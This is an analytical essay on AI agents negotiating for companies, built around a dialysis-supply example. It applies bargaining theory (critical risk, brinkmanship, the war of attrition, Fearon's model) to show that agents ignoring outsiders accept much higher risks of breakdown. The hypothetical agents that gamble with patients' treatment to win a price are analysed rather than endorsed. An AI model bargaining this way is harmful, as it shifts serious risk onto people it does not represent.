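# When AI agents bargain and outsiders bear the cost of failure

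## Bargaining at the risk of breakdown

Negotiations often carry risks for people who take no part in them. Failed wage talks at a railway can strand passengers, and a failed settlement between two governments can bring war to people in a third country. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargaining among unions, firms and states since at least the 1930s. The same questions now apply to AI systems, because a company or public body can hand a negotiation to a program that makes and answers offers by itself.

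Suppose a hospital operator buys all its dialysis fluid from a single manufacturer. The contract ends on Friday, and each company has given the renewal to an AI system with instructions to get a good price. If the systems agree, treatment continues, and the price affects only how much money each company keeps. If they don't, deliveries stop. The hospital operator loses income and has to pay for emergency transfers, and the manufacturer loses its biggest customer. A rival hospital chain may gain a little business. The patients, whom neither system represents, lose a treatment they need several times a week to stay alive.

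In a made-up example, an agent that gets its own price gains 10, and one that accepts the other side's price gains 4. If deliveries stop, each agent loses 90 and the patients together lose 900.

### The parties and the terms

An *agent* here is the AI system that bargains, and its *principal* is the person, firm or state it bargains for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the words in much the same way and tends to reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. *Breakdown* is the costly event that follows if the agents fail to agree, such as a strike, a crash, a war or the end of the dialysis deliveries. An *outsider* is anyone harmed by a breakdown who is neither a bargaining agent nor its principal. How closely an agent's goals match its principal's interests is a separate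 problem, and for now each agent pursues the payoffs it is given.

*Utility* is a number for how much a decision-maker wants an outcome. Game theorists use a version that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960), an economist at the RAND Corporation, explained that these utilities describe preferences among gambles as well as among outcomes that are certain. An analyst gives two outcomes arbitrary values, such as 0 and 100, and sets the rest so that the decision-maker's choices maximise average utility, with each outcome weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks it is.

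No one can use such a scale to compare one person's 90 with another person's 900. The dialysis example therefore also assumes that all its figures are amounts of one thing, such as money or harm valued in money, and that the agents are *risk-neutral*, meaning they value a gamble at its average. A risk-neutral agent doesn't care whether it gets 50 for sure or a fair coin toss for 100 or nothing. Many real negotiators are risk-averse and would accept less than 50 to avoid the toss. In the bargaining model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

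Economists call a cost or benefit an *externality* when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision. The patients' 900 is an externality of the bargaining between the two companies.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The manufacturer's agent could announce that it will stop deliveries unless it gets its price. But it would lose 90 by stopping and still have 4 if it gave in, so the hospital's agent has good reason to doubt the announcement. Ellsberg took up this problem in a series of lectures on coercion in Boston in March 1959. One of them, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND reprinted in 1968, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways to make it more plausible: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably,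 put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Actually being irrational also works, and his example was Hitler.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a different route, in which the threatener doesn't fully control whether the threat is carried out. The threatener doesn't have to be willing to choose disaster, only to start something that might end in one. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. Nobody would believe a driver who threatened to crash on purpose, but at that speed a crash may happen anyway, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by complying. The threat depends on the risk coming in degrees. If the car were safe below sixty and certain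 to skid at sixty, the hitchhiker would know that the driver had no reason to go that fast.

This is *brinkmanship*, which means raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields first. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes Schelling on a state that knowingly creates a danger of war visible to both sides, "a risk that one does not completely control". The uncontrolled part can come from an accident, a third party, or a fault in the decision-making process. In the dialysis case, the two agents might let Friday come very close, though neither can predict exactly when a late truck or a miscounted stockroom would turn a delay into a missed treatment.

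A good outcome is weak evidence that a standoff was safe. Schelling compared such standoffs to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to think the game is safe. If each standoff carries a 6% risk of breakdown, ten in a row will avoid it about 54% of the time. A company that judged its negotiating agent by results alone could easily conclude after ten good contracts that the agent's methods were fine.

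Schelling also explained why a threatener might want the risk to be small. Unlike a promise, a threat burdens the person who makes it when it fails rather than when it succeeds. If threats never failed, an extreme threat would be no worse for the threatener than a modest one. But threats do fail, because the other side may misread them, may have already committed itself to not yielding, or may want something different from what the threatener assumed.

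If the chance of such a failure is 10% in the dialysis case and the manufacturer's agent threatens certain breakdown, it wins 10 nine times in ten and loses 90 once in ten. Its average is 0, less than the 4 it would get by yielding. If it instead threatens a 6% chance of breakdown, and yields if the threat fails but breakdown doesn't occur, its average rises to about 8.8 and the overall probability of breakdown falls from 10% to 0.6%. A risk slightly above 6% is just enough to make the hospital's agent yield, as the next calculation shows.

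The result assumes that a threat's chance of failing is the same whatever its size, an assumption Schelling himself called somewhat special. If bigger threats fail less often, a bigger one may be the better choice. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who use Schelling's idea to model the Cuban missile crisis, still draw the general lesson that the risk of error forces a strategist to use the smallest threat that will work. In the dialysis calculation, all of that restraint comes from the 90 that the manufacturer's agent stands to lose, and the patients' loss is not counted.

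### The critical risk

Now look at the choice from the side of an agent under pressure. It can yield, or it can stand firm and accept some risk of breakdown. Let W be what it gets if it stands firm and wins, S what it gets by yielding, D its *own loss* in a breakdown, and p the probability of breakdown if it stands firm. Standing firm brings W with probability 1 − p and costs D with probability p. The agent therefore stands firm as long as

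(1 − p)W − pD ≥ S.

Moving the terms with p to one side gives W − S ≥ p(W + D), and so

p ≤ (W − S) / (W + D).

The right-hand side is the *critical risk*, the probability of breakdown below which the agent prefers standing firm to yielding. The numerator is what the agent can gain by holding out, and the denominator is the difference between its best and worst results. With W = 10, S = 4 and D = 90, the critical risk is 6/100, or 6%. At a 2% risk of breakdown, standing firm is worth 8 on average. At 6% it is worth 4, the same as yielding, and at 10% it is worth nothing.

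The critical risk changes considerably with the stakes. If the other side improves its offer so that yielding brings 7 instead of 4, the critical risk falls to 3%. If winning is worth 22 instead of 10, it rises to about 16%.

Ellsberg also applied the term "critical risk" to nuclear war. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which he drew from the same Boston lectures, is about when the Soviet Union would prefer a surprise nuclear attack to waiting. Waiting was the gamble, since it led either to no war or to an American first strike, and attacking was the sure option. Ellsberg defined the critical risk as the probability of an American strike that would leave Soviet leaders indifferent between the two. His ratio is the one above, with "no war" for W, "strike first" for S and "strike second" for −D. He wanted the Soviet critical risk to be high, because the Soviets would then keep waiting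 unless they were very sure of an American attack. In brinkmanship, a high critical risk is bad because it makes a party more willing to stand firm, which is the dangerous option.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had already used the same comparison in 1930, in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, to analyse wage bargaining. Each side works out the highest risk of conflict it would run rather than accept the other's latest offer. In Zeuthen's account, the side with the lower limit makes the next concession. If the hospital's agent has a limit of 3% and the manufacturer's agent 6%, the hospital's agent concedes next.

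Schelling derived the same ratio by working out how much risk a threatener has to create. He set the threatened party's payoff at 1 for defying the threat and getting away with it, 0 for complying and −X for disaster, and found that the threat works once its risk exceeds 1/(1 + X). With the dialysis figures, X is about 15.7 and the threshold is again 6%, so the least risk the threatener has to create equals the most that the other agent will bear.

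The formula is best read as describing a single agent's willingness to take a chance, given what it believes. The 6% is not a forecast of how often talks collapse. The p in the formula is the agent's own estimate, and Ellsberg was explicit that such probabilities are subjective. An agent that thinks the risk is 3% when it is really 20% will stand firm and believe it is being prudent. The side with the higher limit may not win, because each side usually has to guess the other's limit. Robert Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models a nuclear crisis with this kind of uncertainty, partly to give the idea of critical risk a firmer basis. It reports several inconsistencies in earlier analyses, a number of which had concluded that the more resolute state prevails.

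### Why talks fail when both sides prefer a deal

Both agents in the dialysis case would much rather lose the argument, which is worth 4, than have a breakdown, which is worth −90. They could do better still by tossing a coin over whose price to use, which is worth 7 to each of them on average. (Schelling notes that people often use lotteries to share out things they can't divide.) A standoff with a 6% risk of breakdown and otherwise even odds of winning is worth only about 1.2 to each agent, less than either would get by yielding at once.

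The coin toss is one example of a general result. Breakdown destroys value that the two sides could share by avoiding it. This holds even when bargaining power is very uneven. Game Theory 101's *Crisis Bargaining* explains that when one state has all the bargaining power and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, there are still settlements that both states prefer to fighting.

The literature has some standard explanations for why bargaining fails. One is private information. A side that doesn't know the other's limit has to guess how much to ask for, and in many formal models, as Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) describe them, asking for more could get it a better deal but raises the risk of war. Another is inability to commit, where a settlement is possible in principle but at least one side can't credibly promise to keep it. AI Safety Book's *Conflict* connects this danger with shifts in relative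 power. The two sides may also make incompatible demands, either because they can't divide the thing in dispute or because each expected the other to back off. Rasmusen's model has a simple version of this last problem, in which both players choose how tough to be at the same time and any extra toughness adds to the risk of breakdown.

Handing the talks to AI may not remove any of these problems. Hammond and colleagues grant that AI systems could search through more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements, or act as mediators. But they also point out that the selfish incentives behind a conflict give each party a reason to adopt AI for advantage over the other, and that delegation could increase the speed and scale of conflict. Making each agent perfectly faithful to its principal doesn't help much here, because the agents inherit whatever quarrel their principals had.

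### What counts as conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A mixed-motive setting is one where the agents' goals partly overlap and partly clash, as the two companies' goals do. An outcome is off the Pareto frontier if some agent could do better without making any other agent worse off. The definition covers wars and lawsuits, as well as slower failures such as the exhaustion of a shared fishery.

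If the hospital's agent yields, the payoffs are 10 and 4, and neither agent can gain unless the other loses, so the outcome is on the frontier. Breakdown gives −90 to each, and both would gain from almost anything else, so breakdown counts as conflict. This classification is right, but it would be the same if the patients' loss were zero or 9,000 instead of 900, because the definition counts only the agents' payoffs. The definition also excludes near misses. If the hospital's agent yields an hour before the stockroom runs empty, the payoffs are still 10 and 4 and the outcome doesn't count as conflict, although the patients spent the week at risk.

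The report does deal with harm to third parties elsewhere. It treats collusion as a separate failure, for settings such as markets where people don't want the agents to cooperate at all, and it discusses liability for harms that several systems cause together. But its examples also tend to consider only the parties. Hammond and colleagues argue that two autonomous cars on the same road have nearly identical goals, because the mutual harm of a collision is far greater than the small gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. That is persuasive when the harm is mutual, but less so if the likely victim is a cyclist rather than someone in one of the cars.

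Adding the patients to the list of people who must not end up worse off does little to repair the definition. Suppose the two agents agree on a cheaper, lower-grade fluid that brings each of them 1 more and leaves the patients 500 worse off. Reversing the deal would leave both agents slightly worse off, so the deal is on the frontier even with the patients in the comparison. Under the Pareto test, any loss rules out a change, whether it is 1 or 500. Taking proper account of the patients requires weighing the sizes of gains and losses against each other. The critical risk does weigh amounts, but the only loss in its formula is D, the agent's own.

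## How moving the loss onto outsiders changes the accepted risk

The patients can enter the formula as a second loss. Let E be the *outside loss*, the part of the breakdown cost that falls on outsiders, and let w be the weight that an agent gives it. At w = 0 the agent ignores the patients, and at w = 1 it minds a unit of their loss as much as a unit of its own. A breakdown then takes D + wE from the agent's utility instead of D alone, so the critical risk becomes

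(W − S) / (W + D + wE).

The percentages below are still calculated from made-up figures and assume risk-neutral agents. They illustrate how an effect works and roughly how big it could be, but they are not evidence of how people or AI systems actually bargain.

An agent that counts the patients' losses in full has a critical risk of 6/1,000, or 0.6%. If it gives those losses a weight of one tenth, the critical risk is 6/190, or about 3.2%. If it ignores them, the critical risk is 6%, as calculated earlier, which is ten times the risk it would tolerate if it counted them in full. This multiplier is the ratio of W + D + E to W + D, so it depends on how the outside loss compares with what the agent itself has at stake. If the patients stood to lose only 9, an agent that counted them in full would still tolerate a risk of about 5.5%, so an instruction from its principal to count them would hardly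 matter.

When the outside loss is as large as 900, giving it even a small weight greatly reduces the risk the agent tolerates. A weight of one tenth adds 90, as much as the agent's whole own loss, and cuts the tolerated risk nearly in half. The agent still accepts more than five times the risk it would accept if it counted the patients' loss fully.

### When the agent has nothing of its own to lose

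The agent's own 90 can drop out as well. An insurer might reimburse the hospital operator for a stoppage, or the law might cap what the manufacturer has to pay for one. Suppose this brings D down to zero and the agent still ignores the patients. Breakdown then leaves the agent with nothing, and its critical risk is

(W − S) / W,

which is 60% in the dialysis case. At a 50% risk, standing firm is worth 5 to the agent on average, 1 more than yielding. The patients lose 450 on average from the same decision.

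When outsiders bear the loss, only the prize it would forfeit restrains the agent, and the strength of that restraint depends on the offer it has in hand. If yielding brought 7 instead of 4, the critical risk would be 30%, and if yielding brought 9, it would be 10%. A counterpart that can't rely on the agent's fear of breakdown can therefore still reduce the danger, but it has to offer more.

The 60% is a ceiling only if the agent gets nothing from a breakdown. If it gets B, the critical risk is (W − S)/(W − B). With B = 2, that is 75%. With B = 4, the agent gets as much from breakdown as from yielding, so the critical risk reaches 100% and there is no longer a ceiling. If another buyer had offered a price worth 5 for the same fluid, the manufacturer's agent would rather see the talks fail than accept 4, and no probability of failure would deter it. A deal could still beat breakdown for both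 companies, because they have 14 to share, but the hospital's agent would have to let the manufacturer have more than 5 of that.

Dixit and colleagues' model of the Cuban missile crisis includes leaders who never concede, because they would lose less from catastrophe than from conceding. They guessed that each side had a one-in-ten chance of facing such a leader.

### Risks that create no value

An agent that gives the patients' loss as much weight as its own still accepts a 0.6% chance of stopping their treatment, because it could gain 6 by winning. That 6 comes from the other agent, and the two receive 14 in total whichever of them wins. Economists call such a payment a *transfer*. The standoff decides only who gets the 6, so the best amount of risk for everyone taken together is zero.

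A breakdown would cost 1,094 in total: the 14 that the agents would have shared, 90 for each of the two agents, and 900 for the patients. If an agent counts the patients' losses and runs a 0.6% risk, the average waste is about 6.6. If it ignores them and runs a 6% risk, the average waste is about 65.6. At these limits, making an agent count the patients' losses would remove about 59 of the waste but leave the 6.6 caused by the fight over the transfer.

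Telling the agent to count the other company's breakdown loss too would barely help, since it would lower the critical risk only from 0.6% to 0.55%. If the agent also counted what that company gives up by yielding, winning would bring no net gain and the critical risk would be zero, but few principals would want such an agent to bargain for them.

The prize is sometimes more than a transfer between the two sides. A lower price might let the hospital operator treat more people, or the manufacturer might need a higher one to keep a plant open. A small risk could then be worth taking. If a win for the hospital's agent made the total 1 larger than a win for the other side would, the expected gain would justify a risk of about 0.09%. An agent might also stand firm today so that its counterpart asks for less next year. That can be sensible for its principal, but it mostly protects the principal's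 share of later transfers.

### Two agents in a contest of nerve

In the calculations so far, one agent decided whether to take a given risk. In a real standoff, the risk builds up for as long as both sides hold out, and each side decides based on what it expects the other to do. Scholars have described nuclear crises as "contests of nerves", as Schram and Kenkel (2024) recount, in which each rival hopes the other will give in before disaster strikes. The underlying model is the *war of attrition*, which in its usual form has both sides lose something for every moment they hold out. The lecture notes *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* mention filibusters and competition over technical standards among its uses. In a *contest of nerve*, each moment of holding out instead brings a chance of breakdown.

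Let v = W − S be what an agent gains by winning instead of yielding, and let d = D + S be what it loses if breakdown comes before it yields. An agent that counts outsiders adds wE to d. In the dialysis case, v is 6, and d is 94 for an agent that ignores the patients. Suppose both agents know all this, there is no deadline, and the chance of breakdown is 1% per hour while neither yields.

If the hospital's agent holds out for one more hour, it takes a 1% chance of losing 94, an average loss of 0.94. It wins 6 if the manufacturer's agent yields during that hour. The possible gain balances the risk if the chance of the manufacturer's agent yielding is 0.94/6, or about 15.7%. If that chance were always higher, the hospital's agent would never yield, and if it were always lower, it would yield immediately. The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer's agent.

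An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both agents behave alike, each yields at a rate of 15.7% per hour. A fixed plan would not work here, because if the manufacturer's agent were known to yield at noon, the hospital's agent would wait until noon, and the manufacturer's agent would have done better to yield earlier. The 15.7% can represent a real random choice or the other side's uncertainty about when the agent will yield.

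During any hour there is 1 chance in 100 of breakdown and about 31.3 in 100 that one of the agents yields. Breakdown therefore comes first with a probability of 1/32.3, or 3.1%. In general, if the danger runs at a rate λ and each agent yields at a rate h, the balance requires hv = λd, so h = λd/v. The probability that breakdown comes first is λ/(λ + 2h), which simplifies to

v / (v + 2d).

The overall probability of breakdown does not depend on the rate λ. If the danger were 2% per hour, both agents would yield twice as fast, and the probability would still be 3.1%.

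The formula is closely related to the critical risk. If an agent never yielded, only the other agent's yielding rate would matter, and the probability of breakdown would be v/(v + d), which is exactly 6%. The actual probability is about half that because the agent may itself yield first.

| What both agents take into account | Critical risk of one agent | Breakdown in the contest of nerve | Patients' average loss in the contest |
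|---|---|---|---|
| Own loss of 90 and all of the patients' loss | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| Own loss of 90 and a tenth of the patients' loss | 3.2% | 1.6% | 14.4 |
| Own loss of 90 only | 6% | 3.1% | 27.8 |
| No loss at all | 60% | 43% | 386 |

In the last row, the agents lose nothing and the patients' loss stays at 900. If the agents' losses had shifted to the patients instead, the patients would stand to lose 1,080, and their average loss would be about 463.

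The differences come from how long the agents hold out. With a danger of 1% per hour, the contest lasts about 18 minutes on average if both agents count the patients fully, about three hours if they ignore the patients, and about 43 hours if they also have nothing of their own to lose. The hourly danger is the same in all three cases, but the patients are exposed to it for longer when the agents take longer to settle.

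The principals would see little sign of this in their agents' own results. In the symmetric equilibrium each agent is always willing to yield, so its average result equals what it would get by yielding, which is 4. For agents that ignore the patients, this holds whether their own loss is 90 or zero. Together the two agents average 8 instead of the 14 they could have shared, so they waste 6, the full value of the prize. This is a known property of the war of attrition. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) note that in John Maynard Smith's original 1974 version, the average time costs equal the value of what the contestants are fighting over. The two companies' average results therefore stay the same while the patients' average loss rises from 27.8 to 386.

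#### If only one agent counts the outsiders

The two agents need not have the same goals. If d₁ and d₂ are their respective losses, each agent's yielding rate has to keep the *other* agent indifferent, and the probability of breakdown becomes

1 / (1 + d₁/v + d₂/v).

Suppose the hospital's agent counts the patients' loss in full, for a total loss of 994, and the manufacturer's agent ignores it, for a loss of 94. The probability of breakdown is then about 0.55%, much closer to the 0.3% when both agents count the patients' loss than to the 3.1% when neither does. The patients lose 4.9 on average.

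That is good for the patients, but the equilibrium is also strange, because the hospital's agent wins about 91% of the time despite having far more to lose. The manufacturer's agent has to yield very quickly, since otherwise the hospital's agent would not hold out at all. This follows from the indifference condition, but it is hard to believe as a forecast, because most people would expect the side with more to lose to give in.

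In one equilibrium, the manufacturer's agent is certain to stand firm forever, so the hospital's agent does best by yielding at once. Because the hospital's agent will yield, the manufacturer's agent does best by standing firm. The probability of breakdown is zero, and the hospital operator pays the higher price. There is also an equilibrium in which the manufacturer's agent yields at once. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson showed in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) that such asymmetric equilibria always exist, and gave conditions under which there is also a continuum of equilibria with partly random outcomes. In the dialysis case, one side may yield at the start with some probability q, and if it doesn't, the contest continues as described above. The probability of breakdown is then (1 − q) times 3.1%, which is at most 3.1%.

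So the size of the agents' losses affects the risk only if the agents haven't already settled who will yield. Something unrelated to the stakes might settle it. Nalebuff and Riley found a continuum of asymmetric equilibria even when each side's valuation is private, and concluded that an observable difference with no effect on payoffs can support very unequal behaviour. In the dialysis case, the agents might already be used to the buyer's agent conceding first.

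All of these figures also assume that each agent correctly predicts the other's strategy. If both act as though they are in the equilibrium where the other yields immediately, neither yields, and the bargaining is certain to break down eventually.

#### If the agents don't know each other's losses

Dixit and colleagues solved a version of the contest in which each side knows its own cost of catastrophe but not the other's. The contest has thirteen steps, one for each day of the Cuban missile crisis. On each day either side may concede. If neither does, catastrophe strikes with a probability that rises from 1% on the first day to 100% on the last. Winning is worth 1, losing costs 1, and each side's cost of catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The leaders who would suffer most from a war concede first. By the last two days only those with a cost below 1.8 remain, and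 some of these will never concede. The cumulative probability of catastrophe was about 60%. Dixit and colleagues stress that the inputs are informed guesses and the outputs only rough indicators.

Because the soft types leave early, a standoff that has already lasted a long time is more likely to be between parties with little of their own to lose. A principal's insurance or an agent's indifference to patients would put them in that group. The remaining risk to outsiders can therefore be much higher than the average over all standoffs.

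Another result from the same model is a reason for caution about the table above. Dixit and colleagues tried values from 5 to 20 for the highest possible cost of catastrophe and found no substantial change in the results. In the contest with known losses, quadrupling both sides' costs would cut the probability of disaster to roughly a quarter. Part of the difference may come from the model's fixed timetable, under which the danger rises to certainty on the thirteenth day whatever the leaders stand to lose. Some leaders in the model also never concede at any of the values tested.

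### A test in Fearon's model

The contest of nerve leaves little room for compromise, since one side gets the whole prize. But in many negotiations the parties can choose among a range of deals. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon modelled two states that can either divide something or fight over it. In his example, the prize is $100. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full amount. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both would prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

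If A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, measured as shares of what is at stake, then both sides would accept any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the sum of the two sides' own costs, and costs to anyone else don't affect it. If nine tenths of each side's $20 cost fell on a third country instead, war would be worth $48 to each side, and the range would shrink from $40 to $4, although the war would be just as destructive. If neither side bore any cost, the range would shrink to a single point for risk-neutral states, but Fearon points out that risk-averse states would still have deals they both prefer to war.

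Fearon set aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he believed such cases were "very important empirically". Applying his model to losses suffered by outsiders therefore extends it.

Whether a narrower range makes breakdown more likely depends on how the parties bargain. If both know everything, A asks for the most that B will accept and there is no war, however narrow the range. Fearon therefore also considered a game in which A makes one final demand without knowing B's cost. B fights if A's demand exceeds p by more than B's cost.

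Suppose that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and c, and that A demands p + y. B refuses with probability y/c. A's average result is

(1 − y/c)(p + y) + (y/c)(p − a),

which is highest at y = (c − a)/2. The probability of breakdown is then

(1 − a/c) / 2,

provided that a is smaller than c and that A's best demand doesn't exceed everything there is. If a is at least as large as c, A asks only for what B is sure to accept, and there is no breakdown.

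In the $100 example, each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A $20 and B somewhere between $0 and $40. A demands $60, and B refuses one time in four. If outsiders bear nine tenths of every cost, A's cost falls to $2 and B's to between $0 and $4. A then demands $51, and B still refuses one time in four. Shrinking both sides' costs in proportion leaves the risk unchanged because A knows that B, with less to lose from a war, is less willing to concede, and so A demands less.

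The result is different if only one side's costs move onto outsiders. If A's cost falls to $2 and B's stays between $0 and $40, A demands $69 and the probability of breakdown rises from 25% to 47.5%. If B's cost falls to between $0 and $4 and A's stays at $20, A demands no more than $50 and there is no breakdown. So moving the demanding side's losses onto outsiders raises the risk of breakdown, while moving the other side's losses can lower it.

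#### Counting outsiders in the same game

The earlier conclusion that the agents' indifference to outsiders affects the risk can still hold despite this, because ignoring an outside loss usually differs from shrinking every cost in proportion. An agent that starts to count the patients' loss adds a separate amount to its own loss.

Suppose a war would also hurt a third country, and A and B each count this harm as a $10 loss of their own. A's cost of war is now $30, and B's is between $10 and $50. A's best demand is still $60, but B now accepts it wherever its cost falls in that range, so the probability of breakdown falls from 25% to zero. If each side counted the harm as only $5, the probability would be 12.5%. As in the contest of nerve, the risk is higher when neither side counts the harm to outsiders.

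This result occurs because both sides add a known amount to their costs while A's uncertainty about B stays the same. If A isn't sure how much B cares about the third country, the outcome can be worse. Suppose A ignores the third country and thinks B's total cost, including any concern for others, could be anywhere from $0 to $80. A then demands $80, and B refuses 37.5% of the time, up from 25%. A demands more because B might care about the third country, and B refuses if it doesn't.

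B can't easily clear this up by announcing how much it cares. In Fearon's model, every B would like A to believe that a war would do it little harm, because A would then demand less. Fearon showed that if B loses nothing by talking and A doesn't choose at random among demands, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

### How far the models agree

In all of these models, an agent that ignores outsiders behaves the same way whether they stand to lose 9, 900 or 9,000. The average harm to outsiders therefore rises in proportion to what they stand to lose, whatever the probability of breakdown. When all costs in Fearon's final-offer game are reduced in proportion, the risk stays at 25%, but the people harmed by a breakdown are now mostly people who had no say.

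The models differ on whether moving the agents' own losses onto outsiders makes breakdown more likely. The critical risk and the contest of nerve with known losses both imply that it does, often by a large factor. Both hold the prize fixed at 6, so the prize grows relative to the losses as the losses shrink. In Fearon's final-offer game, A chooses how much extra to demand and can reduce that demand as B's losses shrink, so breakdown need not become more likely. A fixed prize seems to better describe a dispute over one indivisible thing, such as which of two clauses goes into a contract or which of two cars takes a gap in traffic. A negotiation over money is closer to the final-offer game.

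The agents' share of the loss matters even when they aren't bargaining. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analysed a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1 and does an expected damage of r to each player, including itself. In the first version of the game, the damages add up if both start. With r = 3/2, neither player wants to start, because each would hurt itself more than it gained. With r = 3/4, both start and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With r = 1/4, both start and end up better off.

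Conitzer varied r to represent different views of how dangerous the technology is. The same three games result if the danger stays fixed and only the players' share of it changes. If the damage stays at the level of r = 3/2 but five sixths of it falls on other people, each player bears only 1/4 per decision. Both then start, and together they gain 1 while everyone else loses 5.

Conitzer also considered risks that don't add together, as when the process either always ends in catastrophe or never does, whoever starts it. With r = 3/2, there are then two equilibria: neither player starts, or both do, because a player who expects the other to start adds no further risk by joining in. Whether or not the risks add together, a player acting alone would hold back only if r is more than 1, so moving enough of the damage onto outsiders to bring r below 1 removes that restraint.

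Heavier losses for both sides don't always make them more cautious in every respect, because the sides may also prepare differently for a dispute. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models conventional wars that might turn nuclear by accident. This risk makes war worse for everyone, but a state that wants to deter an attack may need to spend either more or less on conventional forces than it would in a world without nuclear weapons, depending on the case.

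Some ways of reaching agreement also don't depend on the agents' losses. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, studied two parties who both know that failing to agree is wasteful, but don't know how much the other would dislike it. In their simplest example, the two must agree on which of them gets a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they can't. If both are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, any procedure that treats them alike and always ends in agreement must be equivalent to that coin toss, however much either fears disagreement.

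The reason is easiest to see when the parties' losses from disagreement are independent. Suppose a party could get better terms by claiming that it would lose little from disagreement. If the procedure never ended in disagreement, the claim would carry no risk, and every party would make it. A procedure that rewards indifference to disagreement must therefore sometimes end in disagreement. Van Damme and Lang prove that the result still holds when the losses are correlated, as long as every combination of losses is possible and the parties can trade off their gains at a constant rate, for instance by paying each other money.

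In the dialysis case, tossing a coin to decide whose price to use would put the patients at no risk, whether or not either agent cared about them. Each agent would also average 7 from the toss, more than the 4 it gets in the symmetric contest of nerve, even if neither had anything of its own to lose. But if an agent thinks its counterpart will yield at once, it expects 10 from standing firm and has no reason to settle for a coin toss.

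## How a principal's incomplete stakes reach its agent

In the examples so far, each agent started with a loss to count. A real agent gets its goals from a principal, and those goals can leave out part of the loss. The hospital operator may feel little of the patients' loss, since the patients are the ones who go without treatment (an *exposure gap*). The operator's agent may also count less of the loss than the operator bears, perhaps because nobody wrote it into the instructions (a *transmission gap*).

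Let w_P be the weight that the principal gives to the outside loss E. A person might give it some weight out of conscience, and a company might do so because it would have to pay damages. Let t_D be the share of the principal's own loss D that enters the agent's goals, and t_E the share of the principal's concern for outsiders that does. If the talks break down, the agent counts a loss of

t_D·D + t_E·w_P·E,

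and its critical risk is

(W − S) / (W + t_D·D + t_E·w_P·E).

The weight w in the earlier calculations is the product t_E·w_P.

| Principal's weight on the patients' loss (w_P) | Share of own loss passed on (t_D) | Share of concern for patients passed on (t_E) | Loss the agent counts | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 990 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 6% |
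| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 180 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 45 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

A perfectly loyal agent (t_D = t_E = 1) closes the transmission gap but leaves the exposure gap unchanged. The critical risk is 6% for an operator that cares fully about its patients but whose agent has no instructions about them, and it is also 6% for an indifferent operator with a perfectly loyal agent. The manufacturer's agent could not tell the two apart in the talks. Yet a more loyal agent would lower the critical risk to 0.6% for the caring operator and change nothing for the indifferent one.

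The formula assumes that all of an agent's concern for outsiders comes from its principal. A human negotiator may have a conscience, and an AI developer may train a model to avoid harming people whatever its user wants. Either would add a term to the formula, and the agent could then care more about the patients than its principal does.

### Equal and unequal shares

An agent doesn't need a large stake to bargain as its principal would. Suppose a procurement manager handles the talks for the hospital operator and receives 1% of whatever the operator gains or loses. Winning is then worth 0.10 to the manager, yielding is worth 0.04, and a breakdown costs 0.90. The critical risk is 0.06/1.00, which is still 6%. For a risk-neutral agent, shrinking every gain and loss in the same proportion changes nothing. (A risk-averse manager might gamble more freely with 1% of the stakes than with all of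 them, as people often do when the sums are small.)

If the manager keeps 1% of the gains but bears 0.5% of the losses, the critical risk rises to 0.06/0.55, or 10.9%. The manager then acts as though the operator's loss were 45 instead of 90. If the manager gets a bonus for a good price and pays nothing for a stoppage, the critical risk is 60%, however small the bonus. So t_D has to measure the agent's share of the loss relative to its share of the gain.

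The same applies to the numbers in an AI system's goals. Multiplying every payoff by 100 would not change how a risk-neutral agent bargains, but deleting the line about the stoppage could make it accept ten times the risk of a stoppage.

### A principal that can't pay for the harm

Courts can reduce the exposure gap by making a company pay for the harm it does to others, but a company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. In another of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most the utility can lose is $100 million.

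Suppose a court would order the hospital operator to pay for the patients' entire loss of 900, but the operator would have only 100 left after its own loss of 90. A perfectly loyal agent then counts a loss of 190, and its critical risk is 6/200, or 3%. If the operator could pay in full, the critical risk would be 0.6%. The operator's weight on the patients' loss is 100/900, or about 0.11, although by law it should be 1.

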